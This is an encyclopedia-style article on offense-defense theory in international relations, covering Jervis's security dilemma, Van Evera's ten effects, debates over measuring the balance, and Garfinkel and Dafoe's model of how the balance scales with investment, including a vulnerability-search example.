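# Offense-defense theory in international relations and its use in AI governance research

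## The security dilemma and how easy conquest is said to cause war

Offense-defense theory is a set of hypotheses in international relations about how the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, affects war, arms races and cooperation between states. According to *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001), the theory's most general prediction is that war is more likely when offense has the advantage and peace is more likely when defense does. Political scientists have applied the theory to the outbreak of the First World War, alliances, nuclear strategy and the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Since 2018, AI governance researchers have used it to think about cyberattacks, drones, published research and the misuse of AI.

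Two works laid the foundations of offense-defense theory. George Quester's *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977) traced the offense-defense balance through successive periods of military history. Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) connected the balance to a general account of why states that want peace still arm against each other, and it became the standard version of the theory.

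### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Jervis starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce law. Anarchy permits wars, and it also keeps states from reaching goals they share. He illustrates this with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if every man stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter most prefers that all hunt the stag, then that he chases a rabbit while the others stay, then that all chase rabbits, and last that he stays while someone else leaves. Similarly, each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed among armed neighbors.

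The hunters all prefer to cooperate but may still fail to. A hunter who doubts that his neighbor will stay has a reason to leave, and if he voices the doubt, he gives his neighbor the same reason. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other game in the article, because each player does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates. According to Jervis, the problem depends most on how much a state would lose if it were exploited. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does, but waiting is too dangerous for a state that a surprise attack would destroy.

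States also face difficulties that the hunters do not. A government content with the status quo cannot bind its successors. A country that depends on imports or fears for its borders will seek control over land outside its own territory. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer also make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. Herz had already used the phrase in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) to describe the cycle in which groups without a common authority gather power out of fear and so frighten one another further.

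Jervis illustrates the security dilemma with the British navy. Within a country, a person can put bars on the windows without alarming law-abiding people, but Britain had no equivalent at sea. It needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British navy threatened German trade and colonies whether Britain intended it or not.

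The dilemma matters most for status-quo states, which want to keep what they have and do not seek to expand. Even a world of only such states could slide into an arms race. Their leaders often make the dilemma worse by failing to see it. A government that knows its weapons are defensive, and assumes everyone else knows it too, will read a rival's alarm as proof that the rival has bad intentions. In 1949, for example, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no man pursues.

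### What an offensive advantage means

Jervis says the offense has the advantage when a state can more easily destroy another state's army and take its territory than defend its own. He has in mind an invasion meant to take and hold land. Within this definition, he separates a question about cost from a question about timing.

The cost question is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. The answer mainly affects arms races. As an illustration, suppose 50 cents offsets a dollar. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, its neighbor restores its old level of security with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the additions shrink toward zero, for a total of $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, the neighbor responds to the same $100 million with $150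 million, the first state adds $225 million, and the additions keep growing. When defense has a large advantage, a state can even tolerate a rival with far larger forces.

The timing question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. A first-move advantage shapes how crises unfold because each side has to fear that the other will strike first, and that fear is itself a reason to attack. Jervis compares this to a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who appears to hold a weapon. The two questions often have the same answer, but they depend on different things. A state is under pressure to use its bombers early if an enemy can destroy them on their airfields, but not if they are vulnerable only in the air, however easily they can be shot down there.

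When the offense has the advantage, leaders expect wars to be quick and decisive, with few losses, and this adds to the danger. They keep large forces ready because the fighting would end before factories could make up a shortfall, and they recruit allies in peacetime because there would be no time to find them later. Alliances then harden into opposing camps. Frequent war also makes leaders quick to see aggression in ambiguous evidence.

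### Geography and technology

Geography is one of the two main factors that determine the balance in Jervis's account. It helps the defender when it makes an attacker cross more ground, slows him down or exposes him on the way. Oceans, wide rivers, mountains and buffer states do this. Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan's lack of railways because without them Russia could not use its superior numbers effectively at any point vital to the British Empire. States can also create obstacles. Russia's broad railway gauge complicated supply both for armies invading Russia and for Russian armies advancing abroad.

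The most ambitious attempt of this sort came out of the Washington Naval Conference. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms made both countries safer for a time, because Japan could hope to win a naval battle only close to home, and an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases to attack Japan.

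As for technology, land warfare is largely a contest between fortifications backed by light weapons and the mobile heavy weapons that clear a path through them. The advantage has changed hands many times. From the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them. Firearms gave attackers the advantage at the end of the fifteenth century, and defenders regained much of it in the seventeenth. People living through such shifts judge them poorly. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to the defense, and that a state content with its borders should therefore buy $20,000 missiles rather than half-million-dollar tanks. After later studies of the same war, Jervis could not say which side conventional weapons favored.

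### Telling offensive forces from defensive ones

Jervis's two variables are the offense-defense balance and distinguishability (he calls it differentiation), which is whether the weapons and postures that protect a state differ from those that let it attack. An advantage for the defense only softens the security dilemma, since whatever arms a state buys still threaten its neighbors a little. Distinguishability, he writes, "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. If protective forces cannot attack at all, a state can add to them without making others less secure.

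When offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, status-quo states can recognize one another by the weapons they buy. They also get warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons before using them. And they can agree to ban offensive weapons, as President Roosevelt proposed to the Geneva Disarmament Conference in 1933.

Delegates to the interwar conferences spent much of their time debating whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought they could not, and said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Jervis grants that no simple definition exists and proposes mobility as a rough test. A purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of one's own territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Forts, fixed guns and warning systems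 meet this definition. Weapons with limited mobility are ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles can only be used against an enemy that comes to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the air defenses that covered its advancing troops.

Even if states could clearly distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, a status-quo state may still want offensive weapons because pure defense costs too much, it expects to have to retake lost ground, or it has promised to help an ally. France after 1918, for example, could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only by being able to attack Germany.

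### Nuclear weapons and the four worlds

Jervis treats nuclear weapons as the equivalent of an advantage for the defense when each side has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker. No state can shield its cities from them, but the threat of retaliation makes aggression pointless, so the consequences match those of a strong defense. Security is cheap; deterring a direct attack on the United States cost less than one percent of its national product. Both sides can be secure at the same time. Neither needs to respond to every addition to the other's arsenal, because protecting a retaliatory force costs much less than threatening one. And neither gains by striking first in a crisis.

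Under these conditions, the common-sense view of which weapons are offensive and which are defensive reverses. Defenses for cities become offensive, because a state that could protect its population could attack without fear of retaliation. Land-based missiles are ambiguous, since they can hit either cities or other missiles. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were defensive in Jervis's sense, because they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and were not the weapons used to hunt other submarines. Jervis acknowledges that the equivalence covers only attacks on the homeland. A superpower with distant allies still has to convince others that it would risk destruction to defend those allies.

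Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 comes close. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | The security dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible policies. Most of history comes closest to this. Nuclear version: well-protected land-based missiles, each with a single warhead. | 
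| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and status-quo states get warning of it. Hypothetical nuclear version only: both sides rely on submarines, and both can find and sink them. | Doubly stable. Europe in the 1900s, had its leaders understood their weapons. Nuclear version: both sides rely on submarines that neither can find. |

Jervis classifies Europe before the First World War twice, once as its leaders saw it and once as he thinks it was. The second classification is hard to reconcile with his own remark that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. His case that the defense was stronger than leaders believed is much firmer than his case that the two kinds of force could be told apart.

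### 1914 and the interwar years

Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with limited losses, and Europeans expected the next war to be the same. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, collects statements from soldiers and politicians who thought so. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued mathematically that better guns favor the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire one thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each man fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to ten thousand. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch ignored that defenders shoot from cover at men in the open.

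According to Jervis, this belief led states to seek semi-permanent allies and made military budgets react sharply to one another. Once war seemed likely, each side thought that moving first would let it disrupt the other's mobilization and win an irreversible advantage. Germany saw attack as the best way both to expand and to keep the position it had, so he says that whether its motives in 1914 were aggressive or defensive is partly the wrong question. While the armies rushed at each other, the navies prepared to defend themselves, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts ruled out an attack on a fleet in port.

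In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to defend their own territory, which they could have done without threatening anyone.

After 1918, Britain and France expected the next war to resemble the last. They thought it was safe to arm slowly, and Britain felt less need for tight alliances. The security dilemma weakened, as the theory predicts, and in September 1939 the armies on the Western Front took up defensive positions. This did not keep the peace, because Germany was not a status-quo state and had been looking for a way to avoid another stalemate. Believing that defense has the advantage reassures states that act only out of fear, but it also makes them slower to stop a state that wants to expand.

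Some historians' evidence now counts against the standard reading of 1914. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expected it to be long and bloody, and were not driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first. Jack Snyder, who had helped develop the cult-of-the-offensive account, replied in an exchange of letters, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). If Lieber is right, the theory loses Germany as its leading example of a state that misjudged the balance. The logic of first-move advantage would still hold, but much less historical evidence would support it.

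### Ten effects of easy conquest

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, expanded the theory to include ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. He calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, because conquering is almost never easier than defending in absolute terms. Besides technology and geography, he counts military doctrine, the popularity of governments, and alliances among the causes of the offense-defense balance.

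Three of the effects concern expansion. Easy conquest tempts even moderate states to expand. States whose borders are hard to defend seek wider borders, strongpoints and raw materials. They also resist one another's gains more fiercely. Van Evera explains these effects by arguing that resources become more cumulative, so that a small gain helps a state make further gains and a small loss may be impossible to reverse.

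Easy conquest also encourages preemptive war, in which a state attacks to gain the advantage of moving first, and preventive war, in which a state that expects to grow weaker attacks now to avoid a harder fight later. Van Evera shows why with a force ratio that shifts from 2:1 to 1:2. For example, if state A has 200 divisions and state B has 100, a surprise attack by B that destroys 150 of A's divisions without loss leaves A with 50. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer, B gains little from the strike, because A could not have conquered B before it and B cannot conquer A after it. If an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's forces, A could have conquered B before the strike and B can conquer A after it. B then has a strong reason to strike, and A, knowing this, has a strong reason to strike sooner. The arithmetic is the same if the reversal comes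 from ten years of industrial growth, but A then has a motive for preventive war.

Diplomacy deteriorates as well. Governments turn to the fait accompli because winning a dispute now matters more than avoiding violence. They act without warning and leave others to accept the result or fight over it. They also negotiate less and strike fewer bargains, because cheating brings greater gains and each side demands closer verification of promises that have become harder to verify. Governments keep more secrets too, which makes surprise attack easier, leads opponents to underestimate each other, and leaves fewer people who might catch a mistake in a plan.

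The last two effects strengthen the others. One is that arms races speed up, partly because existing forces matter more in a short war and partly because a government guessing at a secretive rival's strength will assume the worst. The other is that offense dominance reinforces itself, since states buy more offensive forces because those work better, and they back even reckless allies because losing them would be too dangerous.

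Van Evera admits that easy conquest also discourages war in one way, because status-quo states hurry to help an aggressor's victims when they know they could be next, but he thinks the other effects outweigh this one. He also reports a deeper objection from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that if conquest is easy, a state can lose everything in a war, which should make leaders careful. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that he has found very few leaders in history who reasoned that way. However, his reply relies on what leaders have argued, and those who stayed out of a war because it looked too dangerous may have left less of a record than those who fought.

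Van Evera argues that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy produces all ten effects just as real ease of conquest does, because states act on what they believe. He considers this the more important version of the theory, since in modern times real offense dominance has been rare and belief in it common. In his reading of Europe since 1789, war follows the perceived balance more closely than the real one. He counts only two cases in which unprovoked aggressors overran a modern great power, France both times, in 1870 and 1940. He counts six in which a great power fell to enemies it had provoked, usually while trying to escape a danger it had exaggerated or imagined.

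## Whether the balance can be measured and whether it predicts war

In comparing real and perceived offense dominance, Van Evera assumes that a historian can tell how easy conquest was at a given time. Jack Levy had already questioned this in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984). He found that scholars used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean how easily an attacker can conquer territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, or the incentive to strike first.

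Defining the balance by the ease of conquest can give a different result from defining it by the incentive to strike first. Two states with exposed bombers may each have a strong reason to strike first even if neither could occupy the other. A hypothesis that makes sense under one definition can become circular under another. If a scholar measures the balance by how often attackers win, an offensive advantage cannot explain why attackers win, although Levy allowed that it might still explain how often states go to war. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis.

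### Competing definitions

Defenders of the theory responded with narrower definitions. In *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995), Lynn-Jones defined the balance as the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. If it takes three dollars of offense to offset one dollar of defense, the ratio is 3:1 in the defender's favor. Under this definition, only technology changes the ratio, either because someone invents a new weapon, as when cannons made castles cheaper to attack, or because an existing weapon becomes cheaper to build. New technology spreads quickly among major powers, so the balance has one value for the whole international system at any given time.

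In his 2001 paper, Lynn-Jones describes how one could measure the offense-defense balance. Each year the US Army would stage exercises at its training center at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander would get a fixed budget to buy any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander would get larger and larger budgets until attacks succeeded at a set rate, such as 70 or 90 percent. The attacker's final budget relative to the defender's would be that year's balance. If the army refused to hold the exercises, a computer simulation might work instead. The results would show a trend over time, but researchers could hardly reconstruct them for past centuries, and they would not show what leaders at the time believed about the balance.

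Van Evera's definition is much broader because it also includes politics and diplomacy. He suggests measuring the overall balance by either the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, or the advantage in resources the aggressor would need to have a given chance of conquest. The political scientist Richard Betts called this broad concept a "gross megavariable" that mixes the offense-defense balance with relative power.

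In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) tries to separate the offense-defense balance from the balance of power. Let A be the value a state expects from attacking a particular rival, and D the value it expects from defending against an attack by that rival. Any change in technology or geography that raises A − D shifts the offense-defense balance toward offense. A change that only makes one state more likely to win is a change in the balance of power. Fearon uses the example of tanks, which scholars often say gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, although they also say that defense had the advantage on the tank-heavy front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s. Germany did well in 1940 partly because it had worked out how to use tanks before its enemies did. If every army had used them equally well, tanks might have favored the defender.

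### The cost ratio

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann developed the investment definition in most detail, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as a cost ratio: the amount an attacker would have to spend on forces able to take the defender's territory, divided by the amount the defender spends on its forces. A higher ratio favors defense. Whether a state can conquer its neighbor depends on both this ratio and the two states' relative wealth. If the defender spends 10 and the attacker needs to spend 30, the ratio is 3. An attacker with twice the defender's resources can spend only 20, which is too little, but one with four times the defender's resources can spend 40, which is more than enough.

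A cost ratio means little until the analyst has defined the attack, and Glaser and Kaufmann add six specifications. The analyst has to specify the losses the attacker will accept, because an attacker prepared to accept heavy losses may manage with smaller forces. The analyst also has to specify the attacker's territorial goal, since seizing a border province takes less force than occupying a country. The ratio concerns the outcome of wars rather than battles, because an army can break through a front and still lose the war. It assumes that both sides choose their best forces and strategies. It applies to a particular pair of states, and each pair has two ratios, one for each direction of attack. For example, if the people of country A would resist an occupier and the people of country B would not, A is harder for B to conquer than B is for A, even if both have the same weapons.

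Besides technology and geography, Glaser and Kaufmann include in the balance the size of forces, nationalism and the cumulativity of resources, meaning how far an attacker can use what it captures to support further conquest. Larger forces can favor attack or defense. Van Evera notes that the mass armies of revolutionary France could sweep past border forts, but by the First World War armies were large enough to cover an entire frontier, leaving no flank to go around.

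Glaser and Kaufmann exclude first-move advantages, which Jervis had already treated as a separate question from cost. They also exclude alliances, because allies add to one side's resources and so belong with the balance of power. Counting alliances would also make it impossible to use the offense-defense balance to explain why states form them. Fearon gives another reason to exclude them. States may form alliances against an aggressor because they think offense is strong, and fail to form them because they think defense is strong, as in the 1930s. If fear of offensive technology produces firm alliances that keep the peace, a scholar who counts alliances as part of the offense-defense balance would attribute the peace to a defensive advantage, even though the technology favored offense.

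These choices narrow what the theory can explain. A ratio for one pair of states may help predict an arms race between them, but Lynn-Jones points out that it is little help in predicting how common war will be across a system of states, unless one factor is strong enough to affect every pair, as nuclear weapons might. He recommends that scholars stop looking for a single definition and choose the one that suits the behavior they want to explain.

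### Objections to measuring it

The strategist Colin Gray argued that war is too uncertain for anyone to work out the balance beforehand. Glaser and Kaufmann reply that the theory needs only rough estimates, and that military analysts already do the necessary work in net assessments, which estimate how one side's forces would perform a given mission against an opponent's. John Mearsheimer, one of the theory's leading critics, had made a similar assessment of Central Europe, concluding from the forces, terrain and technology that the Soviet Union could not win a quick war there.

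A rough estimate of the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's is good enough when the ratio is far from one. An analyst who puts it between three and five can say with some confidence that conquest would be expensive. But Jervis's account of arms races depends on whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset a dollar of offense, and a rough estimate near one can't show which is true.

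Mearsheimer objects that most weapons serve both attack and defense. Tanks can lead an invasion or a counterattack against one, and he doubts that greater mobility in tank warfare favors the attacker. A thought experiment shows that the balance can still be measured. Imagine two countries that both have tanks, then the same countries with only fixed artillery. Tanks help both attackers and defenders, but either country can take the other's territory only if they have tanks. The analyst therefore has to compare how attack and defense fare when both sides have a weapon, not classify the weapon as offensive or defensive. Fearon finds this argument persuasive for a single pair of states, and it seems right. However, it doesn't solve the problem of distinguishability, because governments would still have to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

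Jonathan Shimshoni argued that technology does not determine the balance because skilled commanders can nearly always engineer an advantage for the offense. But if we assume that both sides make the best use of what they have, one side's cleverness counts as skill and not as a change in the balance. Fearon adds that Shimshoni considers only how well attackers can innovate, although defenders can innovate too.

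The reply preserves the definition, but it makes the balance less useful for predicting actual wars, where armies often make poor choices. Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military operations, argues that how armies use their forces matters more than their technology or numbers. Since the late nineteenth century, he argues, attackers have succeeded when they concentrated at one point, dispersed and hid their troops, suppressed the defenders' fire and moved quickly through any gap. Defenders have made this easier when they deployed with too little depth or kept no mobile reserve. Lynn-Jones doubts that this is a version of offense-defense theory, because Biddle explains battles and not international politics, and he notes that a state's skill is hard to judge before it has fought. Still, if Biddle is right, a cost ratio calculated for ideal armies could poorly predict whether a real invasion will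 succeed.

Assigning a single value to a whole period is even harder. In the nineteenth century, armies became much more mobile and breech-loading rifles made them much deadlier, and nobody has a method for combining these effects. The same invention may also favor offense for one state and defense for another. Fearon thinks these problems make it nearly impossible to infer the overall balance from the technology and doctrines of the time, so he proposes inferring it from how wars between roughly equal opponents turn out. Long, indecisive wars indicate that defense has the advantage, while short wars that end in decisive battles and large transfers of territory indicate that offense does.

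This method avoids classifying anything, but it needs data from decades of wars. It would also wrongly show a shift toward offense if an invention made stalemates rarer without favoring attackers or defenders.

### Van Evera's test on Europe

To test the theory, Van Evera divided European history from just before the French Revolution to the 1990s into eight periods. He scored each period on how far military and diplomatic conditions favored aggressors or defenders, what elites believed about this, and how much the great powers fought one another. He calls the scores "author's estimates" and says he gave each factor roughly the weight it has in standard histories.

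| Period | Military conditions favored | Diplomatic conditions favored | Combined balance favored | Elites thought it favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Offense | Neither | Offense | Offense | High |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Offense | Offense | Offense | Medium |
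| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Offense | Defense | Offense | High |
| 1919–45 | Offense | Offense | Offense | Offense | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

The perceived balance fits the amount of war very well. The real balance fits too, except in 1890–1918, when Van Evera thinks defense was strong and nearly everyone believed the opposite. He considers this a fairly strong test because he knows of no rival theory that explains the whole pattern.

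The scores are less solid than the pattern suggests. There is no rule for combining military and diplomatic factors into an overall score. Strong military defenses outweigh aggressive diplomacy in 1890–1918, for example, but another historian might have called that period mixed. Van Evera says that military technology favored defense until the late 1930s, yet the table lists offense as having the advantage for all of 1919–45. Lynn-Jones singles out the entry for elite beliefs in those years. Germany overestimated how much diplomacy helped aggressors, and other powers overestimated the strength of military defenses. Van Evera treats the two mistakes as canceling out and records a perception close to reality, although virtually all the beliefs behind it were wrong.

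Fearon makes a more serious complaint about an earlier version of this test, in Van Evera's 1984 dissertation. He says that British and German diplomacy provides virtually all of the explanation for the nineteenth century, and that saying defensive diplomacy causes peace is close to saying that war is less likely when states try to avoid it. This complaint is weaker against the published table, because the column for military conditions alone fits the amount of war nearly as well as the combined column. The main question is whether the military column is right, especially whether military conditions favored defense for most of the nineteenth century.

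Van Evera also tested the theory on ancient China and the United States. The number of independent Chinese states fell from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to one in the late third century, which he takes as a sign that conquest was growing easier. War grew more frequent and more brutal over the same centuries. But more frequent war would also have left fewer states, even if conquest had not become easier. The United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times in two hundred years, compared with an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. But Americans may have fought less because their country was a democracy, or because it shared no border with another great power. Van Evera rates the Chinese test as weak and the American one as only a little stronger.

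### War before and after the French Revolution

Fearon's reading of the nineteenth century is nearly the reverse. Fearon used Levy's data on great-power wars to compare 1648–1789 with 1815–1913. He left out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and the First World War because each had changed what people believed about attack and defense.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
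| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Average great-power battle deaths in wars involving a great power | 152,000 | 38,620 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |

By his measure, defense was stronger in the earlier period. Armies spent much of their time besieging fortresses, since an army that marched past one left its supply lines exposed. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could hope for was some small frontier city, or land that would not repay the cost of taking it. The wars of 1815–1913 were shorter and more decisive, which suggests that offense had become stronger. Yet the great powers fought each other less than a third as often, when the theory implies they should have fought more.

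This is a real problem for the theory, but the comparison has only two periods, and much else changed between them. The four later wars between great powers, the Crimean War and the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, do not represent the whole century either. Three of them fall in the years 1856–71, when Van Evera also thinks offense had the advantage. The great powers fought no wars with each other from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914, so those years offer none from which to judge. Fearon suggests that European leaders, having seen what Napoleon's mass army could do, may have cooperated to restrain anyone who tried to build one. In that case offensive technology would have helped to produce peace, but only by frightening governments into better diplomacy.

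### Why easy conquest might breed caution

Fearon explains the peaceful nineteenth century differently, developing the objection that Van Evera reported and set aside. A ruler can fight over a border province with little risk to his throne when defense is strong, but he risks losing it when offense is strong.

Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing a region. Each values a share x of the territory at √x, so losing a province hurts a state more than gaining one would please it. Suppose war brings either total victory or total defeat with equal chances. War is then worth 0.5 to each state, the same as holding a quarter of the territory in peace, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them between 25 and 75 percent. If a stalemate that leaves each with half the territory is as likely as either extreme, the value of war rises to 0.57, the same as holding about 32 percent, and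 the range of settlements both prefer to war narrows to between 32 and 68 percent. Fearon expects negotiations to fail more often when that range is narrow. If so, the stalemates that come with strong defenses make war more likely.

He does not claim that this effect always outweighs the others. Railways and better supply systems make total defeat more likely, but they may also increase the gain from striking first, and short wars can cost less. Both make attack more attractive, so easy conquest could make war more or less likely overall. The theory's main prediction is therefore less certain than Van Evera's ten effects suggest.

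### Neighbors, nuclear weapons and later tests

Some evidence does favor the theory. Distance usually helps the defender, and states mostly fight their neighbors. Fearon cites data in which 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 involved countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so the defensive advantage of distance may not fully explain the pattern.

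Nuclear weapons made it nearly impossible to conquer a great power, and no two great powers fought a major war in the roughly fifty years between 1945 and Fearon's paper. That peace may partly continue an older trend, because great-power wars had been growing rarer since 1495, and Europe had two periods, of 38 and 43 years, without a serious one in the century before 1914. Lynn-Jones argues that the Cold War also fits the theory badly because the United States and the Soviet Union ran a vigorous nuclear and conventional arms race, which should have been unnecessary if defense was as strong as the theory's supporters say.

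Later studies have not given the theory much more support. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that the technological balance explained little about war and peace. His later work on German aims in 1914 also challenged the theory's leading case. In *Offense-Defense Theory: An Empirical Assessment* (2005), Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney tested statistically whether the balance predicts wars and lesser military disputes between states, and found little evidence that it does.

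## Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of how the balance changes with investment

Scholars applied the offense-defense balance to new forms of conflict despite doubts about whether it predicts war. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argued that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance, disputing the assumption of many analysts and policymakers in the 2010s that it favors the attacker. In her account, a balance exists only for a particular operation between particular adversaries, and it depends heavily on how well each organization manages complex technology. Breaking into a network can be cheap, but sabotaging machinery costs much more because the attacker has to know how the physical process works, which engineers often teach each other without writing it down.

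Slayton's main case was Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel designed and used against Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. She estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defense. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), reports that the attack delayed Iran's program by less than three months. But both sides valued the program at around $10 billion a year, so they probably didn't care much about the cost. Slayton argues that a useful measure must include what each side stands to gain. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she describes the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made after the fact. One case with such rough numbers can't show that attacks on machinery usually cost more than defense, though it is evidence against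 the claim that cyberattacks are always cheap.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the AI governance group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), brought the concept to AI governance. In his 2018 research agenda for FHI, *AI Governance*, he asked whether AI would be "defense-biased", meaning that attacking costs relatively more than defending for a given goal. He thought that defense-biased technology would generally make a world of several great powers more stable. He counted first-move advantages as a form of offense bias, and he asked whether people would be able to tell dangerous AI systems from safe ones. He also suggested that rivals would be more likely to reach agreements on AI if a betrayed side had little to lose, for instance because strong defenses made a shift in power unlikely. The agenda covered nearly all of Jervis's theory, but Dafoe's next paper on the subject,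 written with Ben Garfinkel, dealt only with cost.

### From a fixed ratio to a function

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. They start from a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of the attack's success, such as the area of territory captured or just whether the attack succeeded. Analysts can measure investment in money, in capabilities such as armored divisions, or in the utility each side gives up. Utility often matters most for strategy, but money is easier to count.

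Most earlier definitions reduce this function to one ratio. If Lynn-Jones's 3:1 is a fixed fact about an era's technology, an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense must need $6 million to overcome $2 million. But suppose the defender is building a border wall. Half a wall does little because the attacker can go around it, so finishing the wall adds far more protection per dollar than starting it. Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio avoids this problem by taking the defender's spending as given, which makes the ratio a function of that spending, although they did not draw attention to this.

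France's Maginot Line is a real example. Cost was apparently a significant reason France did not extend it along the Belgian border, and the German plan of 1940 exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same war might have gone much better for the defender if both sides had had twice the resources.

They propose two metrics. Ratio-for-success gives the ratio of investments at which the attacker can expect a chosen level of success, S*:

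Ratio-for-success = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

This is the inverse of the cost ratio, so a higher number favors offense, and a cost ratio of 3 becomes one third. Success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of investments. If the defender invests R* times as much as the attacker, this measure equals F(D/R*, D). Van Evera's suggested measure, the chance that an aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources, is a special case.

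Both metrics depend on D, so either can change as spending grows even if the technology stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, for a pattern in which a metric first rises with investment and later falls.

### Searching for software vulnerabilities

Their clearest example is the search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use against a computer system. The attacker gains a zero day when it finds a vulnerability that the defender has not found. The "defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing the software. The model assumes that the software has a fixed number of vulnerabilities, N, that each unit of effort finds one on average until none are left, and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. The attacker's expected number of zero days is then:

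E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) vulnerabilities, and the rest of the formula is the share that the defender has missed. For example, if there are ten vulnerabilities and each side makes an effort of 5, the attacker finds five. Each of the five has an even chance of being one that the defender missed, so the attacker expects 2.5 zero days. The formula gives these results for ten vulnerabilities:

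| Effort by each side | Zero days the attacker expects | Effort the attacker would need to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough |

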